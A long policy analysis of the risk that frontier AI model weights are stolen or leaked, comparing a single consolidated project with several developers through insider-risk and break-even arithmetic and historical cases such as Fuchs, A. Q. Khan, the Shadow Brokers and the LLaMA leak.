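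Those are one government's accusations. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed them as an attack on China's AI development and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

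It is also unclear how much capability a model gains from distillation. The word "appear" in Kratsios's statement matters because public test scores can overstate a model's ability, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 showed. But the measured gap of three to seven months already includes whatever Z.ai and Moonshot AI gained from distillation, because they make some of the best open-weight models. If the agencies are right about how much these companies depend on distillation, a project that stopped outsiders from using its model would widen the gap and make its weights more valuable to steal.

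The outbound limit that protects the weights would hardly affect distillation. A billion tokens of text take up about 4 gigabytes, which could pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in about nine hours. A project has to protect itself against distillation mainly by controlling who uses the model and how much. The American agencies also suggest that companies should secretly give slightly altered answers to users they suspect of distillation. The Next Web objects that a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

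### Signs of an overrated defence

A project may have many security measures that nobody has seriously tried to defeat. RAND calls for outside reviews from SL2 upwards. At SL3, an elite external team should have access to the system's design and code and should test what an insider could do. At SL4, testers should try to extract the weights, both by hand and with automated tools. Thiergart and colleagues require similar tests but let each organisation decide how often to run them. An assessor should ask when the last attempt took place, what the testers were allowed to try, and whether they returned to check the repairs. If the testers found nothing but were only allowed to attack the website, their report is little evidence that the weights are secure.

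Copies outside the main site are another common weakness. RAND warns that a thief can get around otherwise comprehensive security by stealing a less secure copy kept elsewhere, and it treats vendors with access to sensitive information as a separate route. A consolidated project might have many such copies, especially under a plan like Belfield's, which would let licensed bodies in member countries hold the weights. The project should be able to list every copy, including backups, older versions and smaller models, and name the person responsible for each. If compiling the list takes weeks, the project probably doesn't know where all its weights are.

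Deadlines create pressure to make exceptions. RAND gives the example of connecting an outside device to an isolated network to fix an urgent fault. An SL5 organisation would have to refuse, even if the system stayed down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise allow no exceptions at their highest level. Leaders who believe that a rival is close behind may find that rule very hard to keep. A log of the exceptions they granted over the past year, and of how many are still open, will show whether they keep it, which the written policy won't.

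Suppose outside testers have confirmed that a project's main data centre has SL4 protection, but a contractor holds a working copy of the weights with only SL2 protection. Against an intelligence agency, the project is at SL2 until the contractor deletes its copy or raises its protection to SL4. Neither step would recover a copy the agency had already taken.

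## Comparing the theft risk of one project with that of several

Anyone choosing between a consolidated project and a dispersed industry, with several competing developers at or near the frontier, has to weigh how often a model would be stolen or leaked under each arrangement against how far ahead that model would be.

### How merging the developers changes the risk

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers what would happen if the United States merged its leading AI developers, or shut down all but one, so that a single project did all the pre-training. Hadshar and Davidson lean against this, mainly because it would concentrate power. They think its effect on the risk of theft is unclear.

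If nothing else changed, a single project's weights would be harder to steal than those of several companies. Each company has its own network, access systems and security team, and a mistake in any of them could expose a frontier model. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money than any one of the companies. Its ties to the government would also probably give it the best protection the state can offer.

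But other things probably would change. Rival governments might see consolidation as proof that the United States considered the technology decisive, and put more people and money into stealing it. They might also start sooner, before the project had finished building its defences.

The project might also be very large. Some weaknesses increase with the number of organisations, others with the number of staff and buildings. When Hadshar and Davidson posted the note on the forum LessWrong as *Should there be just one western AGI project*, Hadshar gave the example of three companies with 100 employees each merging into a project with 1,000. A foreign intelligence service would then have one organisation to break into instead of three, but 1,000 people to try to recruit instead of 300.

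Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal than those of several projects, but that thieves would be more motivated to steal them. Whether theft becomes more or less likely overall depends on the thief. A criminal group that can't get past the project's defences has to give up, however valuable the weights are. China is much more capable and would have more reason to keep trying. They therefore think consolidation is more likely to keep the weights from spreading to many groups than to stop China from getting them.

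One commenter didn't follow the last step, since better security makes theft harder for China too. Hadshar agreed, but replied that a given increase in difficulty deters China less than it deters weaker thieves. China also wants the weights more, and consolidation might reduce its chances of winning the race by its own efforts.

The point about difficulty fits RAND's scale, on which even SL4 may not stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. The point about the race is weaker, because it depends on the project pulling ahead. If bureaucracy slowed the project, China would have less need to steal its model.

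### Comparing at the same date or the same capability

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that Hadshar and Davidson were comparing a single project with several at the same date, when the single project would have the more capable model. Shah would compare them at the same level of capability, because the risks depend much more on what a model can do than on the year. A thief would then have the same incentive to steal in either case, and the single project would have better security. If consolidation also made dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, Shah would count that as a separate effect.

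Davidson replied that China would try harder to steal a model from a US government project than an equally capable one from private companies, simply because the government had chosen to centralise everything. Hadshar tentatively agreed. Shah found this plausible but pointed out that it assumes the project exists to beat China. A project set up to make AI safe might provoke a different response, although Hadshar thinks such a project is much less likely.

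Shah's method works well for some kinds of harm. A model that can help a terrorist build a biological weapon is equally dangerous whoever trained it, so the better-protected copy is safer. The method works less well when the thief wants a lead over competitors. Suppose five companies would reach some capability four months before outsiders, while a single project would reach it 24 months before them. The two models are equally capable, but stealing the project's model saves the thief six times as much time. The thief therefore has more reason to steal it, even if they don't care who owns it.

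A project that reached dangerous capabilities a year sooner would also have a year less to build defences that meet SL5. Another commenter noted that consolidation might not speed up development, because a single project could more easily stop to investigate a worrying result.

### Whether government could protect several developers equally well

The case for consolidation is stronger if only one organisation can have the best protection. A commenter in the LessWrong thread argued that several projects could never come close to the security of one, because their overall security is that of the weakest. Hadshar expected that the US government could provide SL4, and maybe SL5, to two to five projects. Hadshar also thought the commenter was using the wrong standard, because several projects don't have to be as secure as a single one as long as each is secure enough for the risk.

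Some of the work of strong security only has to be done once, however many developers there are. Once a chipmaker has designed an AI chip that resists physical attack, five developers can buy it as easily as one. But each developer needs its own shielded buildings, vetted guards and skilled testers, or has to wait its turn. Protecting five developers would therefore be harder than protecting one, but probably not five times as hard.

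The companies' incentives may be a bigger obstacle. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much while its competitors didn't would fall behind them. A legal requirement would largely solve this among American companies, because all of them would have to pay. Hadshar and Davidson think companies would work hard to meet such a requirement because so much money is at stake, but they warn that compliance might be difficult to audit. Hadshar's reply therefore depends on inspectors who can tell whether a company meets the standard and can stop it from training if it doesn't.

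### An international project

Whether William MacAskill's plan for an international project, also published by Forethought, would reduce the risk of theft depends on the alternative. MacAskill thinks greater government involvement could make the project more secure than private companies, and that a monopoly would make the weights easier to protect. But the project could be harder to secure than one run by the United States alone, because it would have more participants.

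The size of that effect depends on what each member receives. The plan has nine founding members. If each kept a complete copy of the weights and had an independent 10% chance per year of having it stolen, there would be a 61% chance per year that at least one copy was stolen. MacAskill proposes dividing the encrypted weights, if this is technically feasible, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. On the same assumptions, a thief who needed the parts held by any six of the nine would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting them in a year.

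This protects the weights only while they are stored. To run the model, the project has to decrypt the weights inside its data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. Those sites need the same protection as any other place where the model runs, and their staff answer to several governments with different vetting rules.

Including China in a shared project would change the problem again. One commenter in the LessWrong thread hoped that most of the states able to steal the weights would be members and so wouldn't attack. Another expected the members to run secret national projects and use spies to pass on everything learned in the shared one. The first commenter's hope seems right only if members believe they will keep getting what they were promised, since a state that expects to be shut out later has a strong reason to copy the weights while it still has access.

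### The number of people who can read the weights

Employees can cause a leak without any outside hacker. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote the 2024 report on protecting weights. Nevo imagined the head of an AI company who lets 50 employees read the weights in full and is 98% confident that each one wouldn't steal them.

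The chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one leak. In general, if each of *n* readers stays honest with probability *t*, the chance of a leak is 1 − *t*ⁿ.

| Full readers | 98% trust in each | 99% trust in each | 99.9% trust in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% | 18% |

Nevo doubts that any chief executive has 50 employees they could trust with even 98% confidence, given what the weights are worth and how many ways there are to bribe, threaten or persuade someone. In 2024, hundreds of people still had access to the weights even at the companies Nevo thought took security most seriously.

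The result is very sensitive to the trust figure, and nobody can tell from interviewing an employee whether that figure should be 98% or 99.9%. The result also depends on the period the figure covers. If each of 50 readers has a 99.9% chance of staying honest for one year, the chance of a leak is 5% in the first year and 22% over five years.

Nevo called the estimate "somewhat simplistic", and one simplification is treating the employees' decisions as independent. If their decisions were perfectly linked, so that either everyone stole the weights or nobody did, the chance of a leak would be only 2% with 50 employees able to read the weights and 98% trust in each. Real decisions are partly linked, because employees work for the same managers, hear the same news and often hold similar beliefs. Nevo describes how intelligence services build a story around what a person already believes, for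 example that AI should be open to everyone or that its development should slow down. A story that persuades one employee may well persuade others who share the belief.

Shared causes can also make everyone less trustworthy at once. Suppose each of 50 readers is 99.9% trustworthy in a normal year, but one year in ten the project does something so controversial that the figure drops to 98%. The chance of a leak is 5% in a normal year and 64% in a controversial one, for an average of about 11%. An assessor who had seen only normal years would underestimate the risk by about half.

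The formula also assumes that every dishonest reader succeeds. Nevo says colleagues usually suspect something when an insider is spying, so a project that makes it easy to report suspicions can catch some thieves in time. Requiring two people for any full access also helps. With 50 readers at 99.9% trust, the chance that at least two are dishonest is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for at least one. At 98% trust, the chance of at least two is still 26%, although the two would have to find each other.

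Limits on copying speed also help. If a staff member could receive results at no more than 100 bits per second, a speed Nevo suggests, they would need about 7,600 years to copy the hypothetical model. Such a person hardly counts as a full reader, even if they work with the weights every day.

Merging companies reduces the insider risk only if it reduces the number of people who can read the full weights. If five developers have 50 such readers each, and each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 22%. A merged project that kept all 250 readers would have the same chance of a leak, but the leaked model would be much further ahead. Cutting the number to 50 would lower the chance to 5%.

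### A model of one project against five developers

The same arithmetic applies to every kind of theft. Suppose, for ease of calculation, that each of five developers has a 10% chance per year of having its weights stolen. If the five risks are independent, the chance of no thefts in a year is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of at least one is 41%.

In the five-developer scenario, others would match the stolen model within four months, so a 41% yearly chance of theft gives an expected loss of 1.6 months of lead per year. A single project with a 24-month lead would have the same expected loss if its yearly chance of theft were about 7% (1.6 divided by 24). Consolidation reduces the expected loss only if the single project's risk is below this break-even level, which rises to 14% for a 12-month lead and 27% for a 6-month lead.

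The calculation counts only whether at least one theft happens, because a thief who has stolen one model gains little from a second of similar ability. If different thieves took different models, each theft would matter. Five developers would then suffer an average of half a theft per year and lose an average of two months. The break-even risk for the 24-month project would rise to about 8%.

Whether the projects' theft risks are independent makes a much bigger difference. AI developers rely on much of the same software and hardware, and Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that AI software is "shockingly insecure" even by the standards of the software industry. A flaw in a shared component could expose all of them. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, Russian hackers put a backdoor into the updates of one widely used program. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the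 hackers exploited the backdoor in more than 200 of them.

If all five developers could lose their weights only through the same flaw, either all of them or none would have their weights stolen in a given year, and the yearly chance of any theft would be 10% instead of 41%. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which each developer has a 5% chance of theft through a shared flaw and enough separate risk to bring its total to 10%.

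| Source of the developers' risk | Chance of at least one theft per year | Expected loss in months | Break-even risk, 24-month lead | Break-even risk, 12-month lead | Break-even risk, 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weaknesses only | 41% | 1.6 | 7% | 14% | 27% |
| Half from a shared flaw | 28% | 1.1 | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Shared flaw only | 10% | 0.4 | 2% | 3% | 7% |

A single project has to meet a stricter target when the developers share weaknesses, because merging five companies that would be breached together anyway removes little risk. A project that kept using the same flawed software would also start with the same 10% risk, well above its 2% break-even. The bottom row is an extreme case, though, since companies with different staff, buildings and suppliers can't share every weakness.

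Security also varies between companies. One commenter in the LessWrong thread considered this a major disadvantage of having several projects, since thieves can target the least secure one. If four developers had a 5% risk and the fifth had 30%, the average would still be 10%, and the chance of at least one theft would rise only from 41% to 43%. But a thief who can make only one attempt would have a 30% chance of success by choosing the weakest developer, compared with 10% if all five were equally secure.

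Better government protection for the companies also lowers the break-even risk for a single project. If each of the five developers had only a 2% yearly risk, the chance of at least one theft would be just under 10%, and the break-even risk for a project 24 months ahead would be 1.6%. When the risks are small and independent, the break-even risk is roughly one developer's risk times the number of developers, times their lead divided by the project's lead. With five developers four months ahead and a project 24 months ahead, the project has to be slightly more secure than each of the companies it replaces. If the project's lead were only six months, it could be about three times as likely as any one company to lose its weights and still break even.

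These leads are more realistic for criminals, who rely on open-weight models, than for China. If a theft from one of the five companies gained China seven months, the average lag of Chinese laboratories, and a theft from the project gained it 12 months, the break-even risk would be 24% instead of 14%. An assessor should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of thief, using that thief's chance of success and best alternative to stealing. A single total could hide the result Hadshar and Davidson expect, which is that criminals lose access while China keeps it.

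### When months are a poor measure of harm

The model treats losing a 24-month lead as exactly six times as bad as losing a four-month lead. That is reasonable if the harm depends on how long the thief has an ability that others lack, but the true ratio could be much higher or much lower.

The theft of a large lead may do more harm per month of lead than the theft of a small one. A thief with a model four months ahead might write somewhat better attack software, which defenders could handle much as they do other new threats. A model 24 months ahead might find software flaws faster than anyone could repair them, or let a rival state automate its own AI research. If harm grew with the square of the lead, losing the 24-month lead would be 36 times as bad as losing the four-month one, and the project's break-even risk would drop from 7% to about 1%.

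The break-even risk is based on average losses, so it also doesn't reflect how those losses are spread out. At 7% per year, the project would have a 30% chance of at least one theft in five years, and each theft would mean a loss of 24 months. The five developers would have a 93% chance of at least one theft, but each would mean a loss of only four months. A government that could recover from several small losses but not from one large one should therefore require the project's risk to be below the break-even level.

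The extra months hardly matter for other harms. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the main worry was someone using a stolen model "to do something terrible". If the stolen model can help someone start a pandemic, the developer having a better model a few months later makes little difference. If the models in both scenarios were already capable of this and a single theft were enough, the harm would be the same whatever the lead, and the project would break even at 41%.

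A thief may also be unable to use the whole lead. A criminal group without enough chips to run the best model at scale might gain little more from a 24-month lead than from a 12-month one, which would raise the break-even risk.

The break-even risk for the 24-month project therefore ranges from about 1% to 41% depending on the choice of harm, a wider range than any of the leads in the table produces. Someone who mainly fears terrorism should favour consolidation more than someone who mainly fears a sudden shift in power between states, provided that both believe a single project would be harder to steal from.

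### Copies, attackers and the merger itself

Comparing the risk of a single project with that of five separate developers can mislead if the comparison counts organisations and ignores how many places hold the weights. Suppose each place with a working copy has a 3% chance per year of having it stolen. A single project with two such places has an annual risk of about 6%, just under the 7% at which a project with a 24-month lead breaks even. With three places, the risk is about 9%. Belfield's partnership, with its licensed bodies in several countries, could have far more than three.

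Belfield modelled that partnership on the F-35 programme, which is an awkward precedent. According to Ladish, China stole many of the aircraft's plans by breaking into less secure companies involved in the programme and using that access to reach others. Although the United States had only one programme and a strong interest in protecting it, a thief could choose which contractor to attack.

Measures meant to limit a project's power could also make its weights easier to steal. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project might do only the pre-training and safety testing, then share models close to the frontier with several companies that would fine-tune them and sell access. If the companies received the weights, each would become another place to steal them from. If they did the fine-tuning on the project's own machines, they wouldn't need a copy. A leak would also do less damage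 if the shared models were slightly older, because the thief would get a smaller lead.

Another error is to assume that attackers put the same effort into any target. A commenter in the LessWrong thread gave a thief a 50% chance of breaking into a single project. With three companies, the thief would have to divide its resources, so the commenter lowered its chance against each to 33%, which still gave a 70% chance of at least one theft. But if dividing the effort by three also divided the chance of success by three, each company would face a risk of about 17%, and the chance of at least one theft would be 42%, lower than for the single project. The result depends on how much extra effort improves an attacker's chances, which nobody outside an intelligence agency knows well.

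Ladish argues that the leading states can break into almost any target, but that the expense forces them to choose among targets. They spend millions of dollars finding software flaws that nobody else knows about, and each use of a flaw risks exposing it. Deciding where to use its best tools is easy for a state with one target but harder with five.

Suppose a state that used to run one major operation a year against each of five developers directed all five operations at the single project. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, half the 10% chance against each of the old companies, the project's yearly risk of theft would still be 23%. To keep that risk below 7%, the project would have to reduce each operation's chance of success to about 1.4%.

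Most comparisons also leave out the period when the project is being set up. If the government merges the companies, engineers have to connect networks not designed to work together, move huge files and give thousands of people new accounts. If it shuts down all but one, the closed companies still hold weights that someone has to find and delete, and some of their staff will be angry about losing their work. Either way, a rival state would know that the defences were unfinished.

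Suppose this period lasts two years, with a 20% chance of theft each year, and the risk then falls to 3% per year. If the project were only six months ahead during the merger and 24 months ahead afterwards, its expected loss over five years would be 4.6 months, compared with 8.2 for the five developers. The merger would be worth the risk because theft would be most likely while the project had a smaller lead to lose. If the project were already 24 months ahead when the merger began, the expected loss would be 11.8 months, and merging would be worse than keeping the five developers separate, even though it ended with excellent security.

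A patient attacker could cause the larger loss in either case. Nevo, speaking to Rodriguez and Harris, estimated that the SolarWinds hackers had undetected access for about 14 months. A state that got into the project's network during the merger might copy nothing at first and wait for a better model. To prevent this, the project would have to build new systems instead of merging the old ones, and have testers search them for intruders before it trained anything far ahead of the competition. Leaders who created the project to win a race might not accept the delay.

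## Checking the estimate against past thefts and leaks

These calculations assume the yearly risks and also assume that a thief gains the project's whole lead. Nobody has a record of stolen frontier weights to test these assumptions against, but we can compare them with four other closely held secrets that were stolen or leaked: the design of the atomic bomb, the gas centrifuge, a collection of American hacking tools, and an early language model from Meta. The cases differ mainly in how much the new holder needed besides the secret.

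### The Manhattan Project

The wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs is probably the closest precedent for a consolidated AI project. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) says that the programme employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak and that the FBI ran background checks on all of them. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, security officers listened to phone calls and read the mail. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that they caught no spies there, although historians now know of four.

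The most damaging of the four was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived when Britain merged its bomb programme with the American one. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) explains that Fuchs mattered so much because he was a senior theorist who attended meetings across the laboratory's divisions and had earlier helped design a plant for enriching uranium. Oscar Seborer, another of them, was an army technician who worked on the bomb's firing circuits. The laboratory gave technicians only the information their jobs required, so Seborer probably had little else to steal.

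That rule would protect weights only if the project split the file, because a technician who can read the whole file can copy the whole model.

The Manhattan Project's leaders thought they had kept the secret. An internal history written in 1944 claimed that prompt action had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information" (Aftergood, 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*), but Fuchs was already spying by then. A memo from the US military's codebreaking agency (AFSA, 1950) dates his identification to August 1949, the month of the first Soviet nuclear test. Investigators found him only because codebreakers had deciphered wartime Soviet messages. The cipher was unbreakable in theory, but *Venona* (Haynes and Klehr, 2017) describes how a Soviet procedural error made it vulnerable. The FBI had concluded by 1956 that Seborer was probably a spy too, but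 the public didn't learn his name until 2019.

The Soviet Union was slow to use the intelligence it received about the atomic bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that a British report showing a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Klaus Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, but Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested a bomb based on the American design on 29 August 1949, four years and two months after receiving the description.

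Historians disagree about how much longer the Soviet programme would have taken without the spies. In November 1950, Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said Fuchs had saved it one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), summarising Holloway's book, says the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from abroad. Haynes and Klehr think espionage as a whole saved "several years" and a great deal of money.

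The estimates differ partly because some cover only Fuchs and others cover all the spies. National pride also plays a part. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb, and the scientists responded by publishing the secret record of their own work. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, says the quarrel was also about whether Russia could do original science or had to keep borrowing from the West. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can put a good number on the time saved, because the Soviet scientists redid all the work themselves. The physicist Rudolf Peierls explained in a 1995 review for The New York Review of Books that they had to redo it because they couldn't be sure Fuchs's description was reliable.

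A stolen design also didn't provide the material for a bomb. In August 1945, the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough uranium. Soviet scientists had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany that year, and one of them later said that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By that account, the stockpile saved about as much time as Fuchs did, going by the middle of History Today's range. The programme missed its original target date of 1947 by two years. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

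These figures allow a rough check on the assumption that a thief gains the whole lead. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945. If the Soviet Union would have followed between the start of 1951 and the end of 1952 without espionage, it would have been five and a half to seven and a half years behind. Espionage shortened that gap by 1.3 to 3.3 years, or roughly a quarter to just under half. Stealing a bomb design therefore closed only part of the gap, even for a country with excellent physicists and almost unlimited labour.

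Historians also disagree about whether those years mattered. History Today describes them as insignificant beside a nuclear confrontation that lasted for decades. Haynes and Klehr doubt that Stalin would have approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 if he had not yet had a bomb. If they are right, the gain of a year or two contributed to a war, and measuring the harm only by the time gained would badly understate it.

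The Manhattan Project is also evidence about how likely theft is. A project with a 7% yearly risk, the break-even level for a 24-month lead, would have about a 20% chance of at least one theft in three years. Los Alamos had at least four spies in less time than that. One case can't establish a rate, and the Manhattan Project was unusual because its spies worked for a wartime ally whose ideology several of them shared. Fuchs could also carry much of what he knew in his head, while nobody can memorize 3 terabytes of weights. Still, anyone who claims that a national project's yearly risk would be below 7% should be able to say what it would do better than the Manhattan Project did.

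### URENCO and the Khan network

URENCO is a British, German and Dutch consortium that enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to separate the form needed for reactors and bombs. Its centrifuge designs leaked through a Dutch subcontractor, FDO, which hired the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan in May 1972. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that Khan visited the consortium's advanced plant at Almelo within a week of starting. He was not cleared to go there, but his employers let him visit many times.

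India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Later that year, the Dutch partner asked him to translate documents about two German centrifuges that were more advanced, and this work gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to the designs. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials.

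Dutch intelligence had been watching Khan almost from the beginning. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, later said he was told that year that Khan was stealing secrets. According to Dawn, Lubbers said the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so it could follow him and learn more. Laufer dates two such American requests to the late 1970s and early 1980s. Either way, officials had strong suspicions long before Khan's technology reached other countries.

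The consortium's other members may have known much less. Hansard (1980) records a British MP asking why the Dutch government had taken four years to tell Britain about the breach. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, replied that a confidential Dutch report examined how well officials had understood Khan's activities, but she wouldn't discuss its findings. Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, says the secret report had concluded by July 1979 that Khan had been able to copy a very advanced centrifuge, while the version the government published said investigators couldn't prove beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken or passed on secrets. Members of an international AI project could also know too little about a theft if the country where it happened was too embarrassed to tell them.

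Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than 28 months after Khan left the Netherlands. It had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s. The list of suppliers was probably as important as the blueprints, because Pakistan had to buy parts it couldn't make. It had started buying them from URENCO's European suppliers in August 1975, before Khan left. The first stolen design also wasn't good enough. Arms Control Wonk (2006) cites Western officials who said Pakistan had dropped it by about 1985 in favour of one of the German centrifuges.

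That change helped spread the technology further. Khan now had parts for older centrifuges that the country no longer needed, and he had reportedly begun ordering twice as many components as Pakistan's programme required. Western intelligence services apparently missed his move from buying to selling. Iran probably received its first components around 1989, and Laufer reports that more than 2,000 had followed by 1995. Transfers to North Korea may have begun around 1997, though their dates and contents are very uncertain.

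Libya was the best-documented customer because it later disclosed what it had bought. From 1997 it received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for about 200 more, and in 2000 it ordered parts for 10,000 of a more advanced type. It also obtained blueprints for a nuclear weapon, reportedly of Chinese origin. In October 2003, authorities intercepted a ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later.

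The second spread therefore took about 13 years to reach Iran and more than 20 to reach Libya, partly because each new customer needed another supply of precision parts. Those parts had to travel by ship or plane, which gave governments a chance to stop them. A state that stole model weights could pass them on in an afternoon. It would have good reasons not to share them while the model gave it an advantage, but Khan's surplus centrifuges show how that could change. Once the state has a better model, the old one is less valuable to it, and buyers with nothing comparable may still pay a great deal for it.

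### The Shadow Brokers

The third case involves software, so the new holders needed no factories. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and offer them for sale. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. The newest files in its first batch dated from 2013, so the tools may have been out of the NSA's control for up to three years before anyone announced it.

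The most harmful release came on 14 April 2017. It included EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing to let an attacker run code on other computers in a network. On 12 May, 28 days later, WannaCry, ransomware that locked users' files and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England, the attack disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts, and thousands of appointments were cancelled. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack.

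NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the release. It entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then spread through their networks, destroying data. The US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion and blamed the Russian military. Companies outside Ukraine, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck, suffered much of the harm.

Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw on 14 March, a month before the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, which gave organisations a small adaptation buffer. Installing the patch protected them against that tool, but many still hadn't done so when WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch came out, or when NotPetya struck after 105 days. NotPetya could also collect login details from an infected machine and use them to enter others, including patched ones.

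The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had started using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Symantec thought the group had probably copied the tools after seeing them used in an attack, not stolen them from the NSA. Distillation poses a similar risk for AI models, because it can copy some of a model's abilities from its outputs without access to the weights.

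### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It planned to give the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. By 3 March, someone had posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta's requests to remove copies didn't stop them from spreading.

The leak of Meta's model weights is weak evidence of how hard it is to steal a guarded model. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta had been giving the weights to almost anyone who "asked nicely" and had intended to publish them anyway. The leak is more useful for studying what happened after the weights were out.

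On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on an Apple laptop. It stored each weight in about 4 bits, which shrank the 7-billion-parameter model to roughly 4 gigabytes. Within days, other programmers had it running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer about the size of a bank card. On 13 March, researchers at Stanford University introduced Alpaca, a version of the same model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's models, and the whole process cost less than $600. At the end of the month, another group of academics introduced Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of a larger LLaMA model. The fine-tuning cost about $300.

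University researchers could get the weights from Meta, so not all of this depended on the leak. But the leak let people without an academic affiliation run the derivatives and make their own. Safeguards would have offered little protection. Jeffrey Ladish says his group later removed the safety training from Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, for a few hundred dollars.

LLaMA was already well behind the frontier when it leaked in March 2023. OpenAI released the far more capable GPT-4 eleven days later. The hypothetical project's model, with 3 trillion parameters, would also be more than 400 times as large as the one Gerganov put on a laptop, so people would be unlikely to run it at home within a week. People with access to much larger computers would probably still start fine-tuning and compressing it within days.

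### What the new holder still needed

| Case | When others got the secret | First known result | What they needed besides the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | June 1945 (Fuchs's description) | First Soviet test, after 50 months | Uranium, reactors, expert physicists and hundreds of thousands of workers |
| URENCO centrifuges | December 1975 | First enriched uranium in Pakistan, after 28 months | Uranium, precision parts and foreign suppliers |
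| NSA hacking tools | April 2017 (public release) | WannaCry, after 28 days | Computers, some programming skill and unpatched targets |
| LLaMA | March 2023 (public release) | Laptop version, after a week | A laptop for the smallest version |

In most respects, model weights are closer to software than to a bomb design. They cost almost nothing to copy, and the recipient can test them at once. Soviet scientists had to rebuild every step of the American work before they knew whether Fuchs had told them the truth, but even a leader as suspicious as Beria could check stolen weights in a day by giving the model some difficult tasks.

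Weights are more like a bomb design when the holder wants to run them at large scale, which takes specialised chips and electricity. But the chips are much easier to get than a uranium industry, and many of the most likely thieves already have them.

Thieves need skill most when they try to build a successor to what they stole. Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which turned out not to work. Holloway reports that Soviet scientists kept trying to make a practical weapon from a similar design until early 1954. Their first hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953, used an original Soviet design. Someone who steals weights has a working model, so they can't be misled in quite this way, but they could still waste years on a wrong idea when building its successor.

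A stolen model also differs from a stolen hacking tool in that no single patch can make it useless. Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and the tool then worked only on machines without the patch. A capable model can look for other flaws, or help with tasks unrelated to software. Defenders can still repair flaws before the model finds them, but only the ones they anticipate.

These differences may change the earlier comparison between one project and five developers. If a thief could use only a quarter of any stolen lead, as in the lower estimate for the atomic bomb, the losses would shrink by the same proportion in both scenarios and the break-even risk would stay at 7%. But if any thief needed three months to get a stolen model running at scale, a four-month lead would leave one useful month, while a 24-month lead would leave 21. With a 41% yearly chance of a theft from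 the five developers, their expected loss would drop to about 0.4 months, and the single project would break even only if its own yearly risk were below 2%. The longer the delay, the less a small lead is worth stealing, and the more secure the single project has to be compared with the five developers.

### The thefts nobody has discovered

Historians can study only thefts that came to light, so those by careful thieves may be missing from the record. The Shadow Brokers and whoever posted LLaMA announced what they had. The two nuclear cases are known in such detail partly through luck, because Soviet clerks misused a cipher and Libya decided to disclose its purchases.

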